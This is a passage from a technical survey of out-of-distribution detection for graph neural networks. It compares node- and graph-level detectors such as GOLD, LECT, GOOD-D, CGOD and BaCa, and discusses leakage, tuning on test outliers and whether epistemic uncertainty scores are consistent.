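The last two rows are the fairest test of real outliers, because everything else in the method is the same. Using real outliers raised the result by 5 points on ogbn-arxiv, made no real difference on Cora, and lowered it by 2 points on Twitch. Wang and colleagues suggest that GOLD does less well on ogbn-arxiv because its classifier is right only about half the time there, which limits the generator. Papers from 2015 and 2016 also carry information about how the field was changing, which a generator trained only on older papers lacks.

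GOLD classified slightly fewer ID nodes correctly than GNNSafe on Twitch (68.5% against 70.4%) and ogbn-arxiv (50.6% against 53.4%). GOLD with the diffusion model took about twice as long to train as GNNSafe++ on those two graphs, but about the same time to make predictions.

GOLD's result on Twitch is also fragile. Its second step combines three loss terms for separating the energies, and Wang and colleagues tested every combination. AUROC was 99.5% with all three terms, 10.2% with only the term that trains the detector to tell real from generated nodes, and between 64% and 90% with the other combinations. Someone without OOD nodes to test on could not have known which versions worked well.

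### Outliers from language models

On graphs whose nodes have text, a language model can supply the outliers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, tried two ways to do this with GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model. Both methods then train the GNN with a margin loss like that of GNNSafe++.

- **The identifier.** The language model reads 200 unlabelled nodes from the graph, together with the names of the known classes. Any node that it assigns to none of them becomes a training outlier.
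- **The generator.** The language model receives the names of the left-out classes and writes ten new items for each, such as a title and an abstract.

AUROC in percent for left-out classes, where Wiki-CS is a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science:

| Method | Source of outliers | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | none | 90.7 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 89.2 |
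| Identifier | unlabelled nodes, chosen by the language model | 92.6 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Generator | text written by the language model | 92.2 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 90.0 |
| GNNSafe++ | real, labelled by people | 93.7 | 81.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 |

Both methods performed nearly as well as using real outliers on every graph except PubMed, where the generator trailed by 9 points. Very few outliers were enough to achieve much of the gain. On PubMed, two generated abstracts raised AUROC from 59.5% to 66.9%, and five raised it to 76.7%.

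Xu and colleagues describe both methods as using no real OOD nodes, but the identifier's outliers are real nodes from the graph, and most of them come from the left-out classes. GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted 84% of a balanced set of PubMed papers into known and unknown. If it makes mistakes equally often on both kinds, about three quarters of the outliers it picks from a random PubMed sample would be from the left-out classes. The 200 nodes come from the whole unlabelled part of the graph, which includes the test nodes.

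The generator has a different advantage, because its input includes the names of the classes it must later detect. A library would have such a name if it planned to add a category for a known new field, but not if it wanted a warning about fields nobody has thought of.

Ma, Li and colleagues' method, LECT, removes this advantage by having the language model choose the unfamiliar topics itself. The model sees the names of the known classes, picks some topics close to them and some far away, and writes a text for each invented node. LECT links each invented node to randomly chosen ID nodes and trains the GNN so that, for each such link, the invented node's energy exceeds its neighbour's by a margin $\gamma$:

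$$L = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (E_{\text{outlier}} - E_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

This loss constrains the difference between two linked nodes, whereas GNNSafe++ sets a fixed level for each group. A second loss compares three nodes and requires the gap between an ID node and its invented neighbour to be at least as large as the gap between two linked ID nodes.

With texts written by Llama 3, LECT reached 94.3% on Cora, 88.1% on CiteSeer and 89.4% on PubMed, compared with 93.0%, 84.5% and 84.6% for GNNSafe++. Texts from three other language models gave similar results, between 87.2% and 87.9% on PubMed. Random texts from other datasets gave worse results than the generated texts, but better results than no outliers.

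The language model's training data covers computer science and medicine, so a left-out class in Cora or PubMed is not new to it. It might even generate the left-out class as one of its topics. These tests therefore show how well a language model's general knowledge can substitute for missing labels. They are less informative about fields that emerge after the model is trained.

*Both Topology and Text Matter* (2026) instead uses a language model to assign topics to clusters of unlabelled nodes. It treats nodes as outliers only if their cluster is consistently assigned an unfamiliar topic, because several similar odd papers are stronger evidence of a new field than one is. Like the identifier, this method needs the unfamiliar nodes to be in the graph already.

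### Unlabelled OOD nodes in the training graph

Nodes from left-out classes that stay in the training graph without labels can influence a detector through message passing, and also through the loss, since some losses cover every node. Cai and colleagues describe a variant of GPN whose extra penalty applies to unlabelled nodes, including those from left-out classes, so it trains on the nodes it must later detect.

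Papers do not always describe the set-up clearly. Meneghini and colleagues exclude left-out nodes from training and validation but keep them in the graph. Yu and colleagues exclude them from the training set and bring them back for testing. "Excluded from training" can therefore mean that the nodes are removed from the graph or that only their labels are removed.

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested GEBM with and without the OOD nodes present during training. GEBM had the best average rank without them, but two evidential models, one of them GPN, overtook it on two datasets when the nodes were present. Fuchsgruber and colleagues attribute this to leakage, since evidential training explicitly encourages low evidence for unusual nodes, and they argue that leaving the OOD nodes out of training is more realistic. The choice can therefore change which method wins, but the comparison doesn't measure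 how many points of AUROC come from leakage, because removing the nodes also changes the graph that the model learns from.

*Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (2023) argues for keeping nodes of unknown classes in the training graph. Programs build many networks automatically, so a real graph may well contain such nodes before training. Keeping them is reasonable for a library that classifies its existing archive once, because it already has all the papers, but removing them makes more sense for a service that trains a model today and scores next year's submissions, since those aren't available during training.

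### Known nodes at test time

GRASP adds links between training nodes, so unlike GNNSafe, it needs a list of ID nodes at test time. Tests in the GRASP paper suggested a large effect on some graphs, most of all on Reddit2.

GRASP's advantage over GNNSafe was smaller and less consistent in later comparisons. In Ma, Li and colleagues' tests, GRASP beat GNNSafe by 0.5 points on Cora, 0.8 on CiteSeer and 1.2 on PubMed. In Xu, Yao and colleagues' tests, GRASP was 6.7 points better on PubMed, but 3.3 points worse on CiteSeer and 2.4 points worse on Wiki-CS. Neither comparison gives GNNSafe the reference nodes that GRASP uses, so the differences reflect both the extra information and how GRASP uses it.

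This information is already available if the training graph has been kept and new nodes attach to it, as when new papers cite old ones. It is missing when a model trained on one network runs on another, as in the Twitch test, or when privacy rules forbid keeping the training data.

### Tuning on outliers

Most detectors have settings that affect their scores, such as the number of propagation steps or the weight of an outlier loss. These settings can be tuned for classification using ID nodes alone, but measuring directly how well they work for detection requires OOD nodes.

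For GNNSafe, Wu and colleagues fixed the propagation settings and searched over three learning rates. For GNNSafe++, they also searched over three values of the margin $t_{\text{in}}$, four of the margin $t_{\text{out}}$ and three of $\lambda$, for 108 combinations in total. They report that results depend strongly on $\lambda$ and that its best value differs between datasets. Their validation nodes are ID. They used classification loss to decide when to stop training, but don't say what criterion they used to choose the margins.

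Xu, Yao and colleagues used real OOD nodes for tuning. Their validation set has as many OOD nodes as ID nodes, and they stopped training when the sum of AUROC and ID accuracy no longer improved. All the methods in their table had the same stopping rule, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But even the methods listed as having no outlier exposure benefited from OOD nodes during tuning. According to Cai and colleagues, EnergyDef also used OOD validation data to select its model.

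No published comparison appears to tune the same graph detectors both with and without OOD validation nodes, so the size of the advantage from tuning on them is unknown. GPN's results on Amazon-Photo suggest how much the choice of validation nodes could matter. Validation nodes with Gaussian noise would favour the score from a node's own features, but that score is 15 points worse on left-out classes than the score that includes neighbours.

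The problem also exists outside graphs. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), which deals with images, finds no earlier formal treatment of it. Some researchers had used noise images or slightly altered ID images as stand-ins for OOD validation data, but the noise level or strength of alteration is also hard to choose. On a graph, one could instead withhold one of the known classes during tuning, though this would leave fewer classes to train on. That would suit detecting new classes, but not detecting damaged records.

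Under Wu and colleagues' convention, the FPR95 threshold comes from the ID test nodes, which a user could not identify in advance. A threshold set instead on 100 held-out ID nodes to flag 5% of ID nodes would typically flag between 3% and 7%, even with no shift among the ID nodes.

### Reading a results table

Each kind of extra information is legitimate if the detector would also have it in use:

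| Information | Would have it | Would not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Real outliers in training | a shop with confirmed cases of earlier fraud | a library waiting for the first paper in a new field |
| Names of the unknown classes | a library about to add a planned category | a monitor for unforeseen topics |
| Unlabelled OOD nodes in the graph | a one-off classification of an archive | a frozen model that scores new arrivals |
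| Known ID nodes at test time | a citation index that keeps its old papers | a model moved to another social network |
| OOD nodes for tuning | a service whose staff check flagged items | a service before its first launch |

For any results table, it helps to check:

1. Which rows trained on outliers, and were those outliers from the same source as the test outliers?
2. Did the left-out nodes stay in the graph during training, and did any loss cover them?
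3. Did a language model see the names of the left-out classes or the text of test nodes?
4. Does the score use known ID nodes at test time?
5. Which data decided the settings and the stopping point, and did every method get a similar search?
6. Did accuracy on ID nodes fall when detection improved?

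## When whole graphs are out of distribution

In graph classification, the model predicts one class for a whole graph, such as a molecule, a discussion thread, or the group of people who have worked with one actor. An OOD detector has to decide whether the entire graph is unfamiliar.

### From many nodes to one vector

Message passing works as before, but a pooling step then combines the node representations $h_i$ of a graph $G$ into a single vector, from which the classifier computes its logits. Two common choices are the sum and the mean:

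$$h_G^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i \in G} h_i, \qquad h_G^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} h_i$$

Mean pooling discards a graph's size. If nodes have no features, every node in a ring of 10 has the same representation as every node in a ring of 20, so mean pooling gives both rings the same vector. Sum pooling gives the larger ring a vector with twice the norm. Larger norms can produce larger logits and therefore lower energies, so a graph much larger than any in training may be scored as more in-distribution than an ordinary one. Trivedi and colleagues test G-ΔUQ's calibration under a similar shift in graph size.

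Cai and colleagues point out that pooling can also hide a local anomaly. With mean pooling, one unusual person in a network of 50 contributes a fiftieth of the pooled vector. In *SGOOD*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that ID and OOD graphs commonly differ in their substructures (small groups of linked nodes). Their method builds a second graph whose nodes are these substructures and encodes both graphs together.

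Bazhenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards OOD Detection in Graph Classification from Uncertainty Estimation Perspective* that whole graphs, unlike linked nodes, can be treated as independent cases. An OOD graph has no links to ID graphs, so it cannot distort their predictions or leak into training through message passing. The lack of links also means that a detector cannot average its scores over neighbouring cases, as GNNSafe does for linked nodes.

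### The social collections

The social graphs in these tests come from TUDataset, a public repository. The sizes are averages per graph.

| Collection | One graph | Link | Classes | Graphs | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | an actor and their co-stars | shared film | 2 film genres | 1,000 | 20 | 97 |
| IMDB-MULTI | an actor and their co-stars | shared film | 3 film genres | 1,500 | 13 | 66 |
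| COLLAB | a physicist and their co-authors | joint paper | 3 research fields | 5,000 | 74 | 2,458 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | a discussion thread | one user replied to another | 2 types of community | 2,000 | 430 | 498 |

Independence is only approximate here, because two actors who appeared in the same film belong to each other's networks.

The nodes have no features, so researchers, including Bazhenov and colleagues, often give each one the constant value 1. A GNN that adds each node's value to its neighbours' values then starts with one plus the node's number of links, and it learns only from the pattern of links.

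Researchers mainly create OOD graphs from these collections by leaving out a class, such as one film genre, or by taking ID graphs from one collection and OOD graphs from another. The usual pair of social collections is IMDB-MULTI for training and IMDB-BINARY as OOD.

Two collections can differ in much more than their subject. An IMDB-MULTI graph with the average numbers of nodes and links contains about 85% of all possible links, while an average IMDB-BINARY graph is larger and contains only about half. In this test, a graph counts as OOD if it comes from the other collection, but both collections include romance films, so some OOD graphs belong to a genre that the training data covers. A detector can therefore succeed by picking up a difference in how people assembled the collections, and it can fail on graphs that hardly differ from the training graphs.

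### Uncertainty scores for a graph classifier

Bazhenov and colleagues held out each class of a collection in turn, which avoids the mixture of changes that occurs between collections. On IMDB-MULTI, for example, the classifier trains on two genres, and graphs of the third are OOD. Detectors that rely on a classifier need at least three classes for this setup, so they can't be tested this way on IMDB-BINARY or REDDIT-BINARY.

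Bazhenov and colleagues compared five uncertainty methods and found that none worked well on every dataset. Measures of epistemic uncertainty generally did better than measures of total uncertainty or ambiguity. The study also found that a network can have a "default" class, a known class to which it assigns most OOD graphs. If the representations of these graphs lie close to that class, softmax confidence will be high and the graphs' estimated density will also look normal. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend considering both the graph representations and the predicted class probabilities, since neither was enough on every dataset.

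### GOOD-D: disagreement between two views

A detector can also learn what normal graphs look like without class labels. *GOOD-D* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) does this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to two versions of the same item and different ones to different items.

Other contrastive methods create the second version by deleting links or changing features. Liu and colleagues argue that this can turn an ID graph into an OOD one, and training the network to treat the two as equivalent would make it less sensitive to the differences it should detect. GOOD-D keeps the links unchanged and replaces the node features with a description of each node's position in the graph, which contains the node's number of links and the probability that a random walk starting at the node is back there after one step, two steps, and so on. In a group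 of 13 actors who all worked together, the probability of being back after two steps is 1/12. In a group of 20 it is 1/19, so the description also reflects size.

Separate GNNs encode the feature version and the structure version, and GOOD-D measures three kinds of error:

- **Node level:** how poorly each node's two representations match, compared with those of other nodes in the graph.
- **Graph level:** how poorly the graph's two pooled vectors match, compared with those of other graphs.
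- **Group level:** how far the graph lies from the nearest cluster of training graphs.

The OOD score standardises each error with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the training graphs and adds the three:

$$s(G) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{s_\ell(G) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Suppose the graph-level error is 1.2, with a training mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. This error contributes 3 to the score. A node-level error of 2.5, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, contributes only 1, although the raw error is larger.

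Liu and colleagues tested eight pairs of molecule collections, one pair of protein collections and one social pair, IMDB-MULTI and IMDB-BINARY. They trained on 90% of the ID graphs and tested on the other 10% plus an equal number of OOD graphs. GOOD-D had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten pairs, including 99% on one pair of molecule collections. On the social pair, one of the two exceptions, GOOD-D reached 79.9%, while InfoGraph, an older contrastive method, reached 81.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. InfoGraph reached only 58.7% with an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, so the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of representation on this pair.

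With one class left out, GOOD-D's AUROC was 66% on IMDB-BINARY, 72% on COLLAB and 89% on REDDIT-BINARY.

### Do simple comparisons already work?

Graph kernels measure the similarity of two graphs without a neural network. The Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) kernel gives every node a label, then repeatedly replaces each label with a code for that label and the labels of the node's neighbours. Two graphs are similar if they contain many of the same codes. An ordinary outlier detector can then flag graphs that resemble few training graphs.

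On the IMDB pair, the six kernel detectors in Liu and colleagues' comparison had AUROCs of 48% to 52%, no better than guessing. With classes left out of IMDB-BINARY, COLLAB and REDDIT-BINARY, the kernel detectors scored between 46% and 54%. The codes may be too strict for dense social graphs. In a group of 13 people who are all linked, everyone has 12 links, and in a group of 14 everyone has 13. After one round the two groups have no codes in common, although they are almost the same, so nearly every graph looks unusual, whether it is ID or OOD. This explanation is more likely than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that kernels miss feature information, because the IMDB graphs have no feature information.

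None of these comparisons includes a baseline that scores a graph by its number of nodes or its density alone, so it is unknown how much of the 80% on the IMDB pair such simple statistics would achieve.

### UB-GOLD: 18 methods on 35 datasets

The largest comparison is UB-GOLD, from *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025). It tests detectors built for OOD graphs alongside detectors built for anomalies. Researchers had tested the two kinds separately, although both look for graphs unlike the normal ones. All the detectors train without class labels. The datasets cover toxic molecules, left-out classes, pairs of collections, and molecules split by size, core structure or biological test.

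The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the 18 methods. OCGTL and SIGNET are neural anomaly detectors, and the kernel method combines WL with a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the training data.

| Test | WL kernel | OCGTL | SIGNET | GOOD-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY, left-out genre | 53.0 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 66.7 |
| REDDIT-BINARY, left-out community type | 49.5 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
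| Molecules by size (IC50) | 90.8 | 97.4 | 81.4 | 50.7 |
| Molecules by size (ZINC) | 50.6 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 68.4 |
| Average over 35 datasets | 57.6 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 71.1 |

No method was best on more than 12 of the 35 datasets. SIGNET had the best average, but the order of methods changed even between two size shifts, with the WL kernel 40 points ahead of GOOD-D on IC50 and 18 points behind it on ZINC. Two detectors based on another contrastive method, GraphCL, scored below 32% on IC50, so they rated graphs of unfamiliar size as more normal than graphs of the sizes seen in training. Some size shifts are therefore easy to detect, but a neural detector may still miss them.

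Wang and colleagues draw several other conclusions:

- Anomaly detectors work well on OOD tests, and GOOD-D does reasonably well on anomalies.
- Methods trained as a whole usually beat those that first compute representations and then apply a separate outlier detector.
- Most methods find graphs from another collection easier to detect than graphs of an unfamiliar class from the same collection.
- Most methods get worse when 10% to 30% of the training graphs are secretly OOD. GLADC, one of the anomaly detectors, was the least affected.
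- Some methods with a high AUROC have a mediocre FPR95.

All these scores are upper bounds, because Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 settings for each method and dataset and kept the one that did best on the test set. They did this deliberately, since a validation set with OOD graphs would not normally exist. Selecting settings this way can inflate scores substantially on small datasets. IMDB-BINARY has 100 ID and 100 OOD test graphs, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 4 points around 50%. The best of 20 independent random guesses would typically reach about 58%.

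### CGOD: a limit on false alarms

Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection (CGOD) applies conformal prediction to OOD scores to set a threshold, which these AUROCs do not provide. *Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as rigorously controlling the false positive rate.

CGOD starts from a trained detector and uses two separate sets of ID graphs. With the first set it learns how to create several altered versions of a graph's representation, and it combines their scores into one, so that a single misleading score has less influence. The second set provides the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A test graph with score $s$ gets the p-value

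$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and CGOD flags the graph if $p$ is below the chosen rate $\alpha$. Suppose that 2 of 99 calibration graphs score at least as high as the test graph. Then $p = 3/100$, and CGOD flags the graph at a rate of 5%. With only 10 calibration graphs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, about 0.09, and CGOD could never flag anything at that rate.

CGOD is guaranteed to flag at most a share $\alpha$ of ID graphs on average. According to Cai and colleagues, this guarantee requires that the ID test graphs are exchangeable with the calibration graphs and that the scoring rule does not depend on either group. Exchangeability is easier to satisfy with independent graphs than with linked nodes, but a collection whose ordinary graphs grow over time would still violate it.

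As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds only on average, so CGOD could flag large ordinary networks much more often than small ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many OOD graphs CGOD misses. The AUROC on the IMDB pair is about 80%. If ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about a third of the OOD graphs.

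### BaCa: adapting to the test graphs

CGOD keeps its score fixed during testing. BaCa, from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries*, changes its score as test graphs arrive, without retraining the original network:

1. The trained network gives each test graph an initial score, and BaCa sorts the graphs into probable ID and probable OOD.
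2. For each graph, BaCa estimates a graphon, a table of the probabilities that nodes in different positions are linked. It then averages pairs of graphons within each group and draws new artificial graphs from the results. If two graphons give a link probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, an equal mix gives it 0.7.
3. Two "dictionaries" of limited length store the representations closest to the boundary, one for each group.
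4. A small attention layer, trained during testing on these guessed labels, compares each test graph with the most similar entries. Similarity to the OOD dictionary raises the score and similarity to the ID dictionary lowers it.

The final score is the initial one plus a weighted correction. The table gives AUROC in percent for the ten pairs that Liu and colleagues introduced.

| Detector | IMDB pair | Mean of all ten pairs |
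|---|---|---|
| WL kernel with an outlier detector (best of three) | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| InfoGraph with Mahalanobis distance | 81.4 | 65.7 |
| GOODAT, which also adapts at test time | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| GOOD-D | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| HGOE, trained with outlier examples | 81.7 | – |
| BaCa | 80.9 | 85.3 |

Hou and colleagues list a mean of 78.7% for GOOD-D, but that is for a simplified version. The full version averages 80.7%, which reduces BaCa's lead from 6.6 points to about 4.5, and it beats BaCa on one pair of molecule collections.

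That lead comes mostly from molecules. On the social pair, the best detectors are within two AUROC points of each other. With 150 in-distribution and 150 out-of-distribution test graphs, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of test graphs alone, so these differences are too small to rank the detectors. Hou and colleagues attribute the weak result on this pair to the similar structure of the two collections, which come from the same source.

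BaCa's score for one graph depends on the graphs tested before it. Half of the test graphs in this benchmark are OOD, so the OOD dictionary receives plenty of OOD graphs. If a deployed system received almost only in-distribution graphs, unusual in-distribution ones would fill that dictionary, and the correction could make similar graphs more likely to be flagged as OOD.

Adaptation also removes the basis for CGOD's guarantee. Suppose BaCa updates its dictionaries after a 5% threshold has been computed from calibration graphs. If the update raises every ID score by 0.3 standard deviations, a threshold for normally distributed scores now flags about 9% of ID graphs. If it lowers them by as much, the threshold flags under 3%, and more OOD graphs may go unnoticed. Cai and colleagues conclude that any guarantee for an adaptive detector must account for the updates. One way would be to adapt on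 one batch of test graphs, freeze the dictionaries, and compute the threshold on fresh ID graphs before scoring the next batch. The guarantee would then cover the later graphs, as long as the ID graphs among them still resembled the calibration set.

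## Controlled tests of what the scores respond to

In most benchmarks several things change at once, as with the two IMDB collections, so it is unclear which difference a detector with a high AUROC responded to. Two 2026 studies avoid this problem by generating their own graphs. In the current version of their survey, Cai and colleagues change one property of a graph at a time and record which detectors respond. Meneghini and colleagues grow a graph and check whether scores called "epistemic" shrink, as epistemic uncertainty should.

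### Changing one property at a time

Each of Cai and colleagues' graphs has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes, with about 12 links per node. Every node has 16 features:

$$x_i = 3\,e_{c_i} + r_i\,v + \epsilon_i$$

Here $e_{c_i}$ is a fixed direction for the node's class, and $r_i$ is a hidden role, +1 or −1, that is unrelated to the class and is added along a direction $v$. The noise $\epsilon_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, except along one direction $u_1$, where it is 2. In the three versions of the graph, about a sixth, a third or two thirds of a node's links go to nodes of its own class.

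In the main tests, a random half of the test nodes are OOD, and Cai and colleagues alter them in one of four ways:

| Shift | What changes for OOD nodes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Features | the direction of the largest noise turns by 45° | links, and the class probabilities given a node's features |
| Links | their links mostly join nodes with the same role | features, link counts, number of links between each pair of classes |
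| New classes | each class average turns by 60° into a new direction | links and noise |
| Features and links | the first two together | as above |

The detectors train on separate graphs without OOD nodes, so no test data can leak into training. Six were built for graphs: GPN, GNNSafe, NODESAFE, DeGEM, GOLD and TIDE, which separates the information in features, links and their combination. The other two are softmax confidence and the plain energy score.

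Under the feature shift, the link shift and the two combined, all eight methods had an average AUROC between 48.9% and 51.5%. With new classes, the range was wider, from 45.1% to 63.6%. The next table shows the percentage of new-class nodes that each method accepted when its threshold kept 95% of the ID nodes. Random guessing would accept 95% of them.

| Method | 1/6 of links within class | 1/3 | 2/3 |
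|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.7 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| Energy | 91.5 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| TIDE | 91.6 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| DeGEM | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.3 |
| GPN | 92.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 |
| GNNSafe | 91.6 | 92.7 | 90.4 |
| NODESAFE | 92.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GOLD | 96.9 | 96.6 | 91.6 |

Softmax confidence, the simplest method, was the best in two of the three columns. In the third, DeGEM was ahead by two points, but its results varied by about eight points between datasets. The tests used variants of the released code for TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD, so the figures may understate how well those methods perform.

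A method without a neural network did much better. Cai and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per class to the raw features of the training nodes and scored each test node by how improbable its features were. On new classes, this density score reached an AUROC of about 80% at every level of homophily. On the graph where a third of the links were within classes, its AUROC was 79.5%, compared with 61.1% for GPN.

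### Are the shifts hard by design?

The feature shift is. Because the OOD nodes are a random half of the graph, a node's neighbours say nothing about its own status, and the best possible detector can use only its features. The generator's formulas give that detector's AUROC for a turn of $\theta$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{3\sin\theta}{\sqrt{16 + 9\sin^2\theta}}\right)$$

This is 73% at 45° and would rise only to 80% at a full 90° turn, so the signal the eight methods missed was weak.

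The best achievable detection performance for the link shift is harder to work out. A detector would have to pick up that linked nodes share a role, but the noise in the features is as large as the role signal. Rewiring also alters the neighbourhoods of ID nodes, since half of their neighbours are OOD. A score based on unusual agreement between a node's features and its neighbours' stayed near chance. Cai and colleagues describe another score that uses the hidden roles but report no results for it, so it isn't clear how detectable this shift was.

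If the directions are perpendicular to each other, a new class lies three standard deviations from the known class it resembles, and a detector given both class averages could separate the two with an AUROC of about 98%. The density score uses only the ID nodes. Its squared distance from the nearest class average averages about 16 for ID nodes and 25 for new ones, with standard deviations of about 6 and 8. That implies an AUROC of roughly 82%, close to the measured 80%.

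The trained detectors probably did worse because of message passing. An ID node averages 3 along the direction of the class it resembles and a new-class node averages 1.5, both with noise of 1. That difference alone would give an AUROC of 86%. A layer that averages a node with 12 neighbours shrinks the difference to a thirteenth but the noise only to $1/\sqrt{13}$, so the AUROC drops to about 62%. This rough estimate ignores the random mix of classes among the neighbours, but it comes close to the 61.0% that softmax confidence scored on the most homophilic graphs, where the same classifier classified 98.4% of the ID nodes correctly.

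Score propagation slightly worsened the results, as expected when half of a node's neighbours belong to the other group. On the graphs where a third of links were within classes, energy alone scored 59.9% and GNNSafe scored 57.5%, using the same trained network.

The new nodes in these graphs are scattered at random, more like fake accounts spread through a social network than the clustered left-out classes in Cora. This makes the benchmark harder for graph methods and shows how much they rely on OOD nodes being clustered.

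### Is it a fault to miss a harmless shift?

Whether a score should flag the shifted nodes depends on what the warning is for. The feature and link shifts leave the classes unchanged, so a librarian who wants correct labels has little reason to flag these nodes. Someone checking whether accounts still come from the usual population would want them flagged.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further in its work on image classifiers. Designers want a classifier's output to stay the same when, say, a picture is noisy or comes from another hospital, so using that output to detect such a change works against the design. By this argument, a score near 50% on a harmless shift is partly a sign of a good classifier.

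*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise. The best possible OOD score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which does not depend on the prediction task. Common epistemic scores instead estimate regret, which is how much the model's expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. If a classifier is right about 70% of the time on a kind of paper where the best possible classifier would be right 75% of the time, its regret is about 5 percentage points, whether the paper is old or new.

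The best OOD score reaches 73% under the feature shift. A classifier that ignores the noise direction makes no extra errors when that direction changes, so its regret is the same on ID and shifted nodes, and a perfect epistemic score would reach only 50%. Chance performance could therefore mean that the scores correctly reflected the model's errors or that they were uninformative. Accuracy on the shifted nodes would help to decide between the two, but the study reports it only for ID nodes.

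New classes leave no such excuse, because the model cannot label those nodes correctly.

### PubMed: the best score changes with the model

Meneghini and colleagues started from real graphs and compared how well each model's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works as an OOD score. The table gives the AUROC of the three scores on PubMed, in percent and in that order. S-BGCN-K is Zhao and colleagues' evidential GCN without its teacher network.

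| Model | Left-out classes | Random 0-or-1 features | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 73.0 / 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 56.0 / 64.2 |
| GPN-LOP | 74.8 / 78.1 / 65.1 | 57.8 / 44.6 / 68.9 | 69.6 / 58.8 / 76.7 |
| CUQ-GCN | 71.7 / 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 61.3 / 55.4 | 93.6 / 85.8 / 94.5 |
| S-BGCN-K | 62.5 / 62.7 / 50.0 | 64.6 / 67.9 / 28.8 | 34.2 / 0.1 / 100.0 |

Epistemic uncertainty, the last number in each cell, was not consistently the best at detecting unfamiliar nodes. For left-out classes, it scored highest only with GPN, and with CUQ-GCN it scored 12.6 points below total uncertainty. S-BGCN-K's epistemic uncertainty was perfect on Gaussian noise but far below chance on 0-or-1 noise, while its aleatoric uncertainty ranked almost every Gaussian node the wrong way round. Meneghini and colleagues also found no type of uncertainty that was always best across the other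 graphs.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on images. AUROC depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift, so a ranking of measures under one shift may not hold under another.

The sizes of the epistemic uncertainty scores are also hard to reconcile. On PubMed, the average was 0.000005 for GPN and 0.18 for GPN-LOP, which is 36,000 times as high for the same papers. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it uses only the order of the scores. A user who reads the scores directly would conclude that GPN has almost nothing left to learn and that GPN-LOP has a lot.

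### A test that lets the graph grow

With independent data points, you can easily test whether epistemic uncertainty shrinks by adding more points and retraining. On a graph, extra nodes bring extra links and may change the process being learned. Meneghini and colleagues therefore treat the whole graph as one observation and require the small graph to follow exactly the same probability distribution as a part of the large one. Statisticians call a family of random graphs with this property projective.

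In their main example, every node has a hidden position $U$, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two nodes share a link with probability

$$\Pr(A_{ij}=1) = e^{-15\,|U_i-U_j|}$$

Nodes 0.1 apart are linked 22% of the time, and nodes 0.3 apart about 1% of the time. A node's position also influences its class, one of seven, and its 12 noisy features. A second family of graphs has seven blocks, with many links inside each block and few between them.

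For each family they generated 20 graphs of 10,000 nodes and cut each back to its first 5,493, 3,017, 1,657, 910 and 500 nodes. The models trained from scratch at every size, with labels for 5% of the nodes. To count as consistent, a method must meet two conditions:

1. Its average epistemic uncertainty never rises as the graph grows, and falls at some point.
2. Its predictions settle on those of the best possible predictor, with no uncertainty left about which prediction is right.

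The second condition is necessary because a score divided by the number of nodes would pass the first without measuring anything.

### Why evidential models do not pass

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved for independent data that the usual evidential losses pull a model towards a target that does not depend on the amount of data. Meneghini and colleagues extend the proof to graphs. For the loss that GPN and CUQ-GNN use, the ideal Dirichlet parameters are

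$$\alpha_c = 1 + \frac{p(c)}{\lambda}$$

where $p(c)$ is the true probability of class $c$ for that node, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the term that rewards spread-out distributions. The number of training nodes does not appear.

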